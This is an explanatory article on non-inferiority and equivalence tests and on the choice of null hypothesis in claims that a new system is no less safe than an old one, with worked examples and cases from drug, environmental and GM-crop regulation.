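# Non-inferiority tests and one-sided hypotheses in claims that a new system is no less safe than an old one

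## What it means to claim that a new system is no less safe

A non-inferiority test is a statistical method for checking whether a new product is worse than an existing one by more than a stated amount. Drug companies mostly use it to argue that a new medicine works nearly as well as an established one, but it also applies to harm. A company may need to show that its drug does not cause appreciably more heart attacks than an older treatment, and a maker of medical devices or a developer of AI models may want to claim that a new version is no less safe than the last. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) consultation draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the term "non-inferior safety" to mean that a treatment does not lead to an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction, compared with another treatment, a placebo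 or no treatment. The definition has to allow some increase, because no finite study can show that two harm rates are exactly equal.

### Why the claim needs a tolerance

Suppose a developer runs an old system and a new one through 1,000 independent trials each and counts the serious failures. The old system fails in 40 trials and the new one in 46, so the observed harm rates are 4.0% and 4.6%. Let d be the true difference in harm rate, new minus old, so that a positive d means more harm from the new system. The developer's best estimate of d is 0.6 percentage points, but another 1,000 trials of each system would give somewhat different counts, and the true value could be larger, smaller, or negative.

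The standard error measures how much such an estimate would vary from one study to the next. For two independent proportions, with n trials of each system, it is

SE = √[ p_old(1 − p_old)/n + p_new(1 − p_new)/n ]

With the developer's figures, the standard error is about 0.91 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about −1.2 to +2.4 points. The 95% describes the procedure, not this one interval. Schumi and Wittes explain in *Through the looking glass* (2011) that if someone repeated the experiment endlessly and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would cover the true effect.

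More trials make the interval narrower, but its width shrinks only with the square root of their number. After a million trials of each system, with the same failure rates, the interval would still reach about 0.06 percentage points to either side. Schumi and Wittes point out that only an infinite sample could show exact equivalence, so investigators instead choose a margin before they see the data. This non-inferiority margin, written Δ, is the largest increase in harm that would still count as "no less safe". In this example Δ will be 2 percentage points. Statistics alone cannot determine Δ, because the choice also requires judgement about the harm in question.

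A developer whose new system is clearly safer than the old one does not need the margin, since a large enough study would show the improvement directly. The margin matters when the two systems are about equally safe, or when the new one is slightly less safe but has some other advantage.

### Hypotheses, errors and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which the investigator assumes unless the data contradict it strongly enough to conclude the alternative hypothesis instead. The p-value measures how strongly the data contradict the null hypothesis. It is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data, if the null hypothesis were true. The investigator rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, called the significance level.

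The p-value includes the probability of results more extreme than the one observed. Cox (1982), in *Statistical significance tests*, explains that anyone who accepted the observed data as only just decisive against the null hypothesis would also have to accept more extreme data as evidence against it. The p-value is then the rate at which a person following that policy would reject a true null hypothesis.

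The developer might begin with the null hypothesis that the new system is no more harmful than the old (d ≤ 0) and look for evidence of an increase. This test is one-sided because only an increase in harm counts against the null hypothesis. The estimate is 0.6/0.91, or about 0.66, standard errors above zero, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.25. If the two systems were equally harmful, about one study in four would show an increase at least this large. By any usual standard, the developer has found no statistically significant increase in harm.

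Accepting a new system because a test found no statistically significant increase in harm may be called the no-detected-harm rule. The test can make two kinds of error. A Type I error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, is here a false alarm about a system that is no worse. A Type II error, failing to reject a false null hypothesis, is a missed increase in harm. The rule is weak because the significance level caps the rate of false alarms, but nothing in the test caps the rate of missed increases, which depends on the size of the study and of the increase.

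Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Suppose the true failure rate is 4% for the old system and 6% for the new one. With 1,000 trials of each and a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, the developer's test has a power of about 54%. Almost half of such studies would therefore find no significant increase, even though the new system fails 50% more often.

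Statisticians have complained for decades about people treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, because the word wrongly implies that the trial has shown there is none. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond "non-significant" results* (2026), still call this mistake one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They note that a result can be non-significant because no meaningful difference exists, or because the sample was too small or the measurements too variable to detect one reliably. When the University of Oxford announced their paper, it said that about 50% of research papers and conference presentations contain this misreading, but did not explain how it got that figure.

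### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Investigators can fix this by changing the hypothesis. They can test three different claims about d, each with its own null hypothesis. The limits in the table are from a 95% confidence interval for d.

| Claim about the new system | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | The test succeeds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority: it is safer | d ≥ 0 | d < 0 | the upper limit is below 0 |
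| Non-inferiority: it is not worse by Δ or more | d ≥ Δ | d < Δ | the upper limit is below Δ |
| Equivalence: it differs by less than Δ either way | d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ | −Δ < d < Δ | both limits lie between −Δ and Δ |

A superiority test is a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new system is unacceptably worse than the old one, meaning worse by the margin Δ or more. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the new system safe. A Type I error means accepting a system that is unacceptably worse, and a Type II error means failing to clear a system that is within the margin. Comparing the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval with Δ holds the Type I error rate to 2.5%, because the interval leaves 2.5% on each side.

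Equivalence and non-inferiority are easy to confuse, partly because non-inferiority trials used to be called clinical equivalence trials, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). But non-inferiority is one-sided, so a new drug that turns out better than the old one is non-inferior but not equivalent. Claims about harm are one-sided too, since a large fall in the failure rate would not count against a new system.

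In the developer's study the upper limit is 2.4 points and the margin is 2, so the non-inferiority test fails. The estimate lies about 1.54 standard errors below the margin, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06 against the null hypothesis d ≥ 2, above the required threshold of 0.025. The developer has found no significant increase in harm but cannot rule out an increase of 2 points, because 2,000 trials are too few to settle the matter in either direction. The developer also hasn't shown that the new system is worse by 2 points. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), the FDA statistician Donald Schuirmann wrote that investigators testing for equivalence who fail to reject the null hypothesis should not conclude that it is true, and that further studies of the same products might still establish equivalence.

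A larger study can find that a new system is "no less safe" in the technical sense while also giving good evidence that it does slightly more harm. Suppose that the developer runs 10,000 trials of each system and observes the same rates, with 400 failures for the old system and 460 for the new one. The interval now runs from about 0.04 to 1.16 points. The new system is non-inferior because the upper limit is well below 2, but it is also significantly more harmful than the old one because the lower limit is above zero. Schumi and Wittes give a similar case for efficacy, with a margin of 3 units and an interval running from 1.5 to 2.7 units worse. They advise remembering that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", rather than "inferior".

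The medical literature often uses the opposite signs, because most of it deals with benefit. Schumi and Wittes and the EMA treat larger outcomes as better and subtract the old treatment's result from the new one's, so a trial succeeds when the *lower* confidence limit lies above −Δ. The FDA subtracts the test result (T) from the control result (C) and calls the margin M. Its null hypothesis is C − T ≥ M, and success means an upper limit below M. C and T measure benefit, although the test has the same form as the test for harm in the table. The FDA states that its guidance makes no recommendations on using such designs to evaluate safety. Under every convention, the confidence limit on the unfavourable side must stop short of the margin.

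### Where the method came from

Regulators first had to settle what counts as "the same" for generic drugs. In the 1950s and early 1960s, they relied largely on chemical analysis to compare a generic with the original (Carpenter and Tobbell, 2011, *Bioequivalence*). Brand-name manufacturers, who had an obvious interest in the answer, argued that the same chemical content did not guarantee the same effect. A 1961 pamphlet from their policy research organisation gave examples, including a 50-milligram generic tablet of the anticoagulant dicumarol that had no more effect than a 25-milligram one.

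Events in the early 1970s bore out the general worry. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace public concern to reports of poisoning with the heart drug digoxin. Doctors in the United States were prescribing more generic versions of it, and a company in Britain had unintentionally raised the bioavailability of its tablets (the rate and extent to which the body absorbs the drug) by changing its manufacturing process. Tablets with the same dose of the same substance could evidently act differently. Too little of such a drug may fail to treat the patient and too much may be toxic, so the natural claim to test was equivalence. Demonstrating equivalence became more important in 1984, when the Hatch–Waxman law gave generic drugs a streamlined route to approval in the United States. According to Carpenter and Tobbell, that route depended on the methods for demonstrating bioequivalence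 that the FDA and others had developed over the previous two decades.

The studies are small. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* (2014) describes the usual design, in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original. Half take the generic first and half take the original first, and the investigators compare the concentrations of the drug in their blood after each product.

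For years the standard analysis of these data, which Schuirmann called the power approach, used the wrong null hypothesis. The analyst tested for any difference at the 5% level. If the difference was not significant, the analyst estimated the study's power to detect a difference large enough to matter, and declared the products equivalent if that power was at least 80%. This was better than looking at the p-value alone, but Schuirmann showed that it led to absurd results. In his example, differences of up to 20 units either way are acceptable and the observed difference is 10 units. An analyst with a standard error of 6 would declare the products equivalent, but an analyst with a standard error of 2 would not, because the greater precision makes a tolerable difference statistically significant. The approach also had no fixed error rate. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach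 9.6% in a fairly large study, and its maximum approached 20% as studies grew.

In a 1982 paper on "proving the null hypothesis" in clinical trials, the statistician William Blackwelder accepted that nobody can prove a hypothesis of no difference. According to Laster and Johnson (2002), in *Non-inferiority trials*, he proposed a one-sided test of a different null hypothesis, that the standard therapy is better than the experimental one by a clinically acceptable amount. In this non-inferiority test, an investigator who rejects the null hypothesis has ruled out a loss of that size.

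Schuirmann recommended a pair of such tests for equivalence. The analyst tests one null hypothesis that the difference is at or below the lower limit and another that it is at or above the upper limit, and declares equivalence only after rejecting both. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the limits. In the example above, the 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 20.9 units when the standard error is 6, and from about 6.4 to 13.6 when it is 2. Only the more precise study now passes. Schuirmann said that experts in biopharmaceutics and medicine, not statisticians, should set the limits.

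In 1992 the FDA adopted a rule of this form, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average bioavailability to fall entirely between 80% and 125%. Schall and Endrenyi judged in 2010 that the rule had served patients well. A literature search had found essentially no therapeutic failures of products approved under it, although brand-name companies were petitioning the FDA against generic rivals and had strong reason to publicise any failure. They made an exception for some classes of drug, such as immunosuppressants, whose safety is especially sensitive to how and to whom doctors give them.

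## Choosing the null hypothesis: assume safe or assume unsafe

The choice of null hypothesis determines who must produce evidence about a new system and which error rate the test limits. If the null hypothesis is that the new system is no more harmful than the old one, this is assumed until someone who doubts it produces evidence of harm. If the null hypothesis is that the new system is worse by Δ or more, the developer must produce the evidence, and a weak study counts against release. The significance level caps the rate of false alarms in the first case and the rate at which unacceptably harmful systems pass in the second.

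Scientists usually start from a null hypothesis of no difference. A company that claims a benefit has to refute this hypothesis, which puts the burden of proof where it naturally belongs. But a company that claims safety wants to show that there is no difference, so it can succeed by failing to find anything. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a reflection paper on the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains that the maker of a medicine has to reject the hypothesis of no effect, whereas an applicant who wants to show that a food is safe has to reject the hypothesis that there *is* an effect. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation*, on the US Toxic Substances Control Act, describes the same choice for new chemicals, which can be presumed unsafe until someone proves them safe, or safe until someone proves them unsafe.

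### How often each rule passes a harmful system

Suppose the old system fails in 4% of trials and the new one, unknown to the developer, fails in 7%. The new system is 3 points worse, which is well beyond a margin of 2 points. The developer applies the no-detected-harm rule, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 200 trials of each system, the standard error is

SE = √[ (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.07 × 0.93)/200 ] ≈ 0.0227, or 2.27 points

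An increase is significant only if the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is about 3.74 points. Since the true difference is only 3 points, most studies will fall short of that. The probability is

Φ((3.74 − 3)/2.27) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 63%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below z standard deviations above its mean. With 2,000 trials of each system the standard error drops to 0.72 points and the threshold to 1.18 points, and the harmful system passes only about 0.6% of the time.

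In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points and a Type I error rate of 2.5%, the developer releases the system only if the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors is below 2. With 200 trials, the estimate would have to be below 2 − 1.96 × 2.27, or about −2.5 points, which means the new system would have to look about 2.5 points safer than the old one. A system that is really 3 points worse would pass about 0.8% of the time with 200 trials and about 0.04% of the time with 2,000. The stricter error rate explains little of the gap between the two rules, because at the 5% level this system would still pass only about 1.9% of the time with 200 trials.

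The table gives the same calculation for a new system that is safer than the old one and for one that is equally safe. All figures use the normal approximation.

| True failure rate, new system (old system: 4%) | Trials of each system | Passes the no-detected-harm rule | Passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 200 | 99% | 37% |
| 3% | 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 200 | 95% | 17% |
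| 4% | 2,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 7% | 200 | 63% | 0.8% |
| 7% | 2,000 | 0.6% | 0.04% |

The no-detected-harm rule rewards small studies. A harmful system is a hundred times as likely to pass with 200 trials as with 2,000, and as the study shrinks further, its pass rate rises towards 95%, the rate for a system that is no worse than the old one. Sloppy measurement has the same effect because it also widens the standard error. Under the non-inferiority test, a developer whose system is as safe as the old one has a strong reason to run a large, careful study, because the system would pass only 17% of the time with 200 trials.

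The no-detected-harm rule has the opposite fault in very large studies. In the earlier example with 10,000 trials of each system, the new system was non-inferior but also significantly more harmful than the old one. Under the rule, the developer would have to withhold it, even though everyone had agreed to tolerate that much extra harm. In *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, Cole and McBride (2004) plotted how often an ordinary test of no difference detects effects of various sizes. With 10 samples per group, the test regularly detected only very large effects, but with enough samples it often detected effects that Cole and McBride had defined as too small to matter.

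### Interpreting a finding of "no significant risk"

Many studies of harm have used the ordinary null hypothesis, so it helps to know what we can still learn from them. Between 1961 and 1969, Fuertes and colleagues randomly assigned about 10,000 women in Puerto Rico to an oral contraceptive or another method. Nine of the roughly 5,000 women on the pill developed a blood-clotting disease, compared with eight of the roughly 5,000 in the control group. The investigators reported no significant difference in risk. Other studies had linked the pill to blood clots, and people often cited this trial as evidence that the link was spurious.

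The philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985) uses the trial to work out what such a finding rules out. The observed increase was 2 cases per 10,000 women, with a p-value of about 0.4. If the pill caused 2 extra cases per 10,000, half of all such trials would give a result at least as reassuring as this one, so the trial is no evidence against an increase of that size. If the pill caused 2 extra cases per *1,000*, only about 2% of such trials would give a result this reassuring, so the trial does give good grounds for ruling out an increase that large.

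Mayo turned this reasoning into two rules. A non-significant result is a good indication that the increase in risk is below some figure *f* if such results would be rare when the increase was as large as *f*. It is a poor indication if such results would be frequent even when the increase was *f* or more. She compared the trial to a bathroom scale that reads in whole pounds. An unchanged reading is poor evidence that someone has not gained half a pound, but good evidence that they have not gained five pounds.

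Her second rule is in effect a non-inferiority test that readers can run afterwards with any margin they choose. Applying the confidence interval formula to the trial's counts gives an upper 95% limit of roughly 1.8 extra cases per 1,000 women. The control group's rate was 1.6 per 1,000, so the trial could not rule out that the pill doubled the risk.

Mayo's larger point was that how much extra risk a woman should accept and how large a study to pay for are questions of values. But what increase a completed study rules out is a factual question, and the public can hold experts to the answer. The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters less for a reader who has the raw counts and does the calculation than it does when an agency acts on the headline finding. In 1969, for example, an advisory committee to the FDA reported that trials of this kind had shown no excess risk of clots.

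### The case for presuming harm

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the theory of hypothesis testing, held from the start that the consequences of each error should guide the choice of error rates, and Cole and McBride cite their 1933 paper for this. The resulting convention, usually credited to Neyman, is to frame the hypotheses so that the graver mistake is the Type I error, because an investigator can fix the Type I error rate by choosing a threshold but cannot fix the Type II error rate that way. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) applies this to genetically modified organisms (GMOs). With a null hypothesis of no difference, the most serious mistake is a Type II error, and an experiment that is poorly designed or has too few replicates can make a product look safe only because it could not have detected a problem.

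The environmental economist Talbot Page argued in a 1978 article on toxic chemicals that wrongly accepting a hazard is usually the graver mistake. Adelman quotes the article in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Page compared a false negative, deciding that a dangerous substance is benign, with a false positive, deciding that a benign one is dangerous. After a false positive, society loses the modest benefits of one product, whereas after a false negative it gets those benefits along with a catastrophe that outweighs them.

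The argument can be put in terms of expected losses. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the new system is worse by Δ or more. Let L_release be the loss from releasing such a system and L_withhold the loss from withholding an acceptable one. Releasing the system has the lower expected loss when

q × L_release < (1 − q) × L_withhold, or equivalently q < L_withhold/(L_withhold + L_release)

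If a wrong release and a wrong delay are equally bad, the developer should release the system whenever it is more likely than not to be acceptable. If a wrong release is 20 times as bad, q, the probability that the system is unacceptable, has to be below 1/21, or about 5%. This threshold doesn't translate directly into a significance level, because a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. But it shows why developers need strong evidence of safety before release when a wrong release is much worse than a wrong delay. EFSA considered an analysis of this kind, which requires someone to state the relative losses, and called it statistically interesting but outside the scope of risk assessment.

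A separate argument for presuming harm is based on fairness. Adelman reports the view that people are injured or killed when a regulator is too lenient, whereas an industry pays for unnecessary precautions when the regulator is too strict. Supporters of the precautionary principle conclude that the industry should bear the uncertainty. This could justify presuming harm even when the two errors are about equally bad overall. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* instead treats rules about the burden of proof as only a way to give some errors more weight than others, and on that view the presumption should change whenever the seriousness of the errors changes.

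Statisticians call the two approaches "proof of hazard" and "proof of safety". A proof of hazard looks for evidence against an assumption of no harm, and a proof of safety looks for evidence against an assumption of harm. Irwin Bross contrasted them in a 1985 article, *Why proof of safety is much more difficult than proof of hazard*, and Steven Millard took up the subject in 1987. Dixon's *Assessing effect and no effect with equivalence tests* (1998) cites both in arguing that the usual null hypothesis is inappropriate for proving that a treatment is safe. Ecological field studies are especially likely to have low power, because random variation is large and replication at the scale of a lake or a forest is expensive. *Merging precaution with sound science under the Endangered Species Act* makes a similar criticism of US wildlife reviews, where the data are often sparse and a low-power test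 can deny a threatened species the protection it needs.

### Objections and replies

As the title of Bross's article suggests, proving safety can take a great deal of data, especially when the harm is rare. Mayo calculated that the pill trial would have needed about a million women in each group before a non-significant result could rule out one extra case per 10,000. No one was going to run a trial that large, so a regulator who insisted on such evidence would in practice ban the product, whatever its merits.

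At the same significance level, a test for harm with a 90% chance of detecting an increase of Δ needs about as many trials as a non-inferiority test with a margin of Δ and a 90% chance of clearing a system exactly as safe as the old one. The direction of the null hypothesis is therefore not what makes the study so large. Proof of hazard seems to need fewer trials mainly because a sponsor can clear a system when no harm is detected, even if the study lacked adequate power. EFSA tells risk assessors to ensure adequate power, and gives 80% as the usual minimum.

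When the necessary study is impossible, for example because it would need a million volunteers, the sponsor can report the smallest increase in risk that the data rule out, as Mayo did with 2 cases per 1,000, and leave others to decide whether that is good enough. A regulator may reasonably approve a valuable product on that basis, but it would be accepting an unresolved risk in exchange for a benefit, which is different from finding that there is no risk.

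A second problem is delay. In the table above, a new system that fails 3% of the time instead of 4% is safer, yet with 200 trials the non-inferiority test holds it back about 63% of the time, the same rate at which the no-detected-harm rule passes the harmful system. Adelman accepts that overregulation sometimes does more net harm than underregulation, and claims only that the opposite is sometimes clearly true. If users are being injured for want of the new system, L_withhold is large and Page's argument starts to favour release. The usual answer is that the developer can run more trials, and with 2,000 the safer system passes almost every time. That answer is good when trials are quick and cheap, but much weaker when each trial is a patient whom investigators must follow for years.

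The presumption of harm also favours whatever is already in use, even if it is dangerous. Suppose the old system fails 20% of the time. With 200 trials of each system, a new system with a 10% failure rate would have about a 92% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, but one with an 18% failure rate would have only about a 17% chance. If it didn't pass, people would be left with the worse product. A regulator could respond by allowing a wider margin or a limited release while more data come in. It may also make sense to assess the old system's safety directly, since a comparison cannot show whether either system is safe enough.

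*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessors mainly estimate how large a risk is, and that it is out of date to think of them as testing hypotheses to sort things into "safe" and "unsafe". If so, the debate about which null hypothesis to presume is irrelevant. Cole and McBride agree that estimates are always useful, but point out that people who commission environmental studies often need a decision at the end. They also concede that investigators who can't say how large an effect would matter should, they think, estimate the effect instead of running a test. Confidence intervals narrow the disagreement further, because the same interval gives an estimate of the difference and shows which null hypotheses the data reject. When the interval contains both zero and the margin, a decision-maker still has to decide what to do, and the presumption determines the result.

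### Polluted sites and wastewater

When someone claims to have cleaned up a polluted site, environmental scientists have to decide whether to presume that it is clean or still contaminated. In the early 1990s, Lyman McDonald and Wallace Erickson wrote a chapter that treated whether a disturbed site "has been adequately reclaimed" as a problem of bioequivalence, the framework that drug regulators use for generics. A University of Idaho course, *Assessing Site Reclamation* (2011), teaches that the null hypothesis should be that the site is still in its most recent known condition. A clean site that comes under suspicion is therefore presumed clean, while a site known to have been contaminated is presumed contaminated until whoever cleaned it up shows otherwise. The course warns students that practitioners do not generally follow this rule and that their employers may not accept it.

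It also gives an example in which investigators take five samples from a cleaned-up site and five from a control site and compare the amount of plant and animal matter. They have agreed to call the sites equivalent if the true difference is no more than 10 grams per metre either way. The observed difference is 9.5, with a standard error of 3.85. This is only 0.13 standard errors inside the limit, and with so few samples the test requires 1.86, so the site fails. With this much variation, the site would have passed only if the observed difference had been below about 2.8 grams.

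The principle of the last known condition doesn't settle what to assume about a new product, which has no previous condition. A developer might argue that the old version's good record also applies to a slightly modified version, while a critic might reply that nobody has tested the modification. The stronger the reasons to think a change could affect safety, the less the old record supports assuming that the new version is safe.

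Cole and McBride compared several null hypotheses on real data from New Plymouth, New Zealand, where a port project had dumped 47,000 cubic metres of sand offshore. Divers counted seaweeds and large invertebrates at six reef sites in the path of the sand and at six distant control sites, before and after the dumping. Cole and McBride treated a difference of more than half a standard deviation as biologically important. The ordinary test showed no significant difference between the two groups. When they presumed the groups were equivalent, they found no evidence of an important difference, and when they presumed an important difference, they found no evidence of equivalence, so the conclusion depended on which null hypothesis they chose.

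The study was too small. Cole and McBride calculated that even if the sand had done practically no harm, 60 sites in each group would have given about a 70% chance of showing this, and 80 sites about an 87% chance. Showing equivalence can take less work on the shore, where counting is much easier than diving. In 2003 one of them counted species in 60 small plots at each of three shore sites, which took about six hours in total and was enough to show that two of the sites were equivalent. That task was also easier because it compared particular sites rather than whole groups of them. Cole and McBride had also set the limits for the reef study after collecting the data, so it works better as a demonstration of the method than as a verdict on the dumping.

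*Assessing the efficacy of environmental restoration via noninferiority* (Robinson, Wulff and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the Ashtabula River in Ohio.

Regulators in the United States have applied the argument to wastewater permits. Dischargers have to test whether their wastewater harms aquatic organisms, and the traditional null hypothesis is that it is not toxic, as a training module from the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2024), explains. In *Tests for Bioequivalence of Control Media and Test Media* (1995), Erickson and McDonald objected to treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of no effect, and proposed an alternative. The California Water Boards credit them with the hypothesis and formula for a better test, but note that they did not say how much toxicity was too much, so regulators could not readily use it. EPA set that threshold in its Test of Significant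 Toxicity, which treats a 25% effect as unacceptable in tests of long-term exposure and a 20% effect as unacceptable in tests of short-term exposure. EPA's *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) sets out the basis for using the test in discharge permits.

The new test's null hypothesis is that wastewater is toxic, and the people who had to work with the test disagreed about it. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, a conference paper, argues that the test makes treatment works more likely to appear to violate their permits when they have not. *It is time for changes in the analysis of whole effluent toxicity* supports the test because the traditional approach does not reward laboratories for precise work. Both claims can be true. A laboratory that keeps using a few noisy replicates will fail more clean samples under the new null hypothesis, but it can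 reduce those failures by running more replicates or controlling conditions better. Under the old null hypothesis, the same improvements would have made it more likely to find a violation.

### Genetically modified crops

European regulators of genetically modified (GM) crops adopted both presumptions. Their safety assessment begins by comparing the GM plant with its conventional counterpart, a close relative that lacks the modification. Researchers grow both in field trials and measure dozens of nutrients and other compounds. For years most applicants tested only for differences. These tests found many statistically significant differences that might not matter, and gave no assurance about differences they missed.

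In 2011 EFSA adopted guidance that requires two tests for each compound. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (van der Voet, Perry and colleagues, 2011) sets out the hypotheses. The difference test compares the GM plant with its conventional counterpart, and its null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. The equivalence test compares the GM plant with a set of commercial varieties that people have long eaten safely, and its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a stated limit. EFSA wanted both tests because they serve different purposes. A difference from the counterpart may indicate that the modification has changed the plant's biology, even if the change is too small to matter for food safety. A failure to show equivalence means the plant may lie outside the normal range for the crop, whether or not the modification is the cause.

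The equivalence test needs limits, and almost nobody had established any. EFSA's solution was to grow the commercial varieties in the same field trials and set the limits from the variation between them. The analyst estimates the range that would contain the middle 95% of such varieties, then widens it to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

Field data are noisy, so a strict equivalence test would often fail acceptable plants. Van der Voet and colleagues therefore sort the results into four categories:

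- *Equivalence*: the whole confidence interval lies inside the limits. Requiring this controls the "consumer's risk" of accepting a variety that is not equivalent.
- *Equivalence more likely than not*: the estimate lies inside the limits, but the interval crosses one of them.
- *Non-equivalence more likely than not*: the estimate lies outside the limits, but the interval crosses one of them.
- *Non-equivalence*: the whole interval lies outside the limits. Rejecting varieties only in this case would control the "producer's risk" of losing an acceptable one.

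With the two middle categories, the assessor does not have to treat a lack of evidence as proof of either safety or harm, but has to rely more on judgement.

*Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how the two tests had worked in EFSA opinions from 2017 to 2021. For one GM maize, 68 of 142 comparisons with the conventional counterpart showed statistically significant differences, but no compound fell into either of the non-equivalence categories. For a soybean that combined three modifications, 68 of 120 comparisons showed significant differences, and 17 compounds fell into those categories. Across the opinions, only a minority of the significant differences raised any question about equivalence. When EFSA's experts examined the compounds that had failed both tests further, they often concluded that the changes raised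 no safety concern.

Kleter and colleagues propose dropping the difference test and the conventional counterpart, and keeping only the test whose null hypothesis is non-equivalence. This would make field trials cheaper, and the results suggest that assessors would still examine nearly all of the same compounds. But it would also remove the comparison that best isolates the effect of the modification. The protection given by the remaining test would depend on its limits, which describe how much ordinary varieties differ. Van der Voet and colleagues caution that these are not true safety limits. If commercial varieties differ widely in some compound, the level of that compound in a GM plant can change a good deal and still count as equivalent.

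## One-sided tests, error rates and reading the interval

A non-inferiority test is one-sided, but the rate at which the developer may wrongly pass a system that is worse by exactly Δ has to be set separately. It could be one in forty, one in twenty or one in ten.

People tend to treat the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval and the choice of Type I error rate as a single question. According to Rehal, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Non-inferiority trials: are they inferior?*, the statistical guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, asks for one-sided intervals in non-inferiority trials and treats the choice of Type I error rate as a separate matter.

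### Matching the test to an interval

Let d̂ be the estimated difference and z_α the value that a standard normal quantity exceeds with probability α. A one-sided test at level α rejects the null hypothesis d ≥ Δ when

(Δ − d̂)/SE > z_α, or equivalently d̂ + z_α × SE < Δ

The left side of the second inequality is the upper limit of a two-sided interval that leaves α on each side. A one-sided test at 2.5% therefore gives the same result as a two-sided 95% interval, and a one-sided test at 5% the same result as a two-sided 90% interval.

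The developer's first study, with 1,000 trials of each system, gave a p-value of about 0.06 against a margin of 2 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the chance that a study of this size would pass a new system if both systems had a true failure rate of 4%.

| One-sided error rate | Matching two-sided interval | Limits for d, in points | Verdict when Δ = 2 | Chance of passing an equally safe system |
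|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95% | −1.2 to 2.4 | fails | 63% |
| 5% | 90% | −0.9 to 2.1 | fails | 74% |
| 10% | 80% | −0.6 to 1.8 | passes | 84% |

The developer can turn a failure into a success without running another trial by accepting a 10% error rate. Some cancer trials have used 80% or 90% intervals. A looser rate also lets more systems pass that are as safe as the old one, so it can be reasonable when delay is a serious problem, but the developer has to choose the rate before seeing the data.

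The usual one-sided error rate of 2.5% comes from superiority trials. An investigator who uses a two-sided test at 5% to decide which treatment is better has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the new one if the two are equal. Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, points out that researchers who report a two-sided test may really have run two one-sided tests. Using 2.5% for non-inferiority holds those claims to the same standard as superiority claims.

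The EMA draft of 2025 follows this convention. It calls for two-sided 95% intervals, with 2.5% on each side, even in non-inferiority comparisons, and the sponsor must specify in advance how it will calculate them. The draft applies the same interval to equivalence trials, which it describes as typically involving biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs). Ordinary generics, which the draft does not cover, need only a 90% interval inside their limits. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence can therefore be up to 5% for a generic and 2.5% for a biosimilar. This difference comes more from the history of the two fields than from any calculation of the consequences of the errors.

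Other guidance is less uniform. In 2006, the CONSORT group, which sets standards for reporting clinical trials, recommended two-sided intervals. It allowed a 90% interval for anyone who accepted a one-sided 5% significance level, but called that level questionable. This may be why practice is inconsistent. Rehal and colleagues reviewed 168 reports of non-inferiority trials in leading medical journals. In 73 of them (43%), the stated error rate did not match the confidence interval, or readers could not tell whether it did.

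### The dispute over one-sided tests

Statisticians were arguing about one-sided tests long before non-inferiority trials became common, mostly about tests for a difference from zero. Cox gives an example in which 60 of 100 preferences go to treatment D and 40 to treatment C. If there were no real preference, the probability of 60 or more for D would be 0.029, which is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value also counts equally lopsided results in favour of C and is 0.057, so the data are significant at the 5% level only on the one-sided test. Cox thought the choice was largely a matter of convention, and used two-sided tests himself.

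Critics' first objection to one-sided tests is that they invite abuse. Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009), in *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework*, describe how a researcher with a two-sided p-value of 0.08 may be tempted to quietly invent a "prediction" after the fact, redo the test as one-sided and report 0.04. Martin Bland and Douglas Altman warned against this in 1994. Hurlbert and Lombardi surveyed two journals, *Animal Behaviour* and *Oecologia*, for 1989 and 2005, and found one-sided tests in more than 24% and 13% of articles respectively. They judged that none of these tests had a logical justification and that one-sided tests are rarely appropriate in any discipline.

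Critics also object that a one-sided test gives the investigator no way to respond to a large effect in the unexpected direction. Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010), in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, imagine a scientist testing whether a food supplement benefits birds. If the birds react very badly, a one-sided test for benefit gives the scientist no grounds for treating this differently from no reaction. Ruxton and Neuhäuser accept such a test only if researchers explain why a large difference in the unexpected direction would mean no more to them than a weak result in the expected one.

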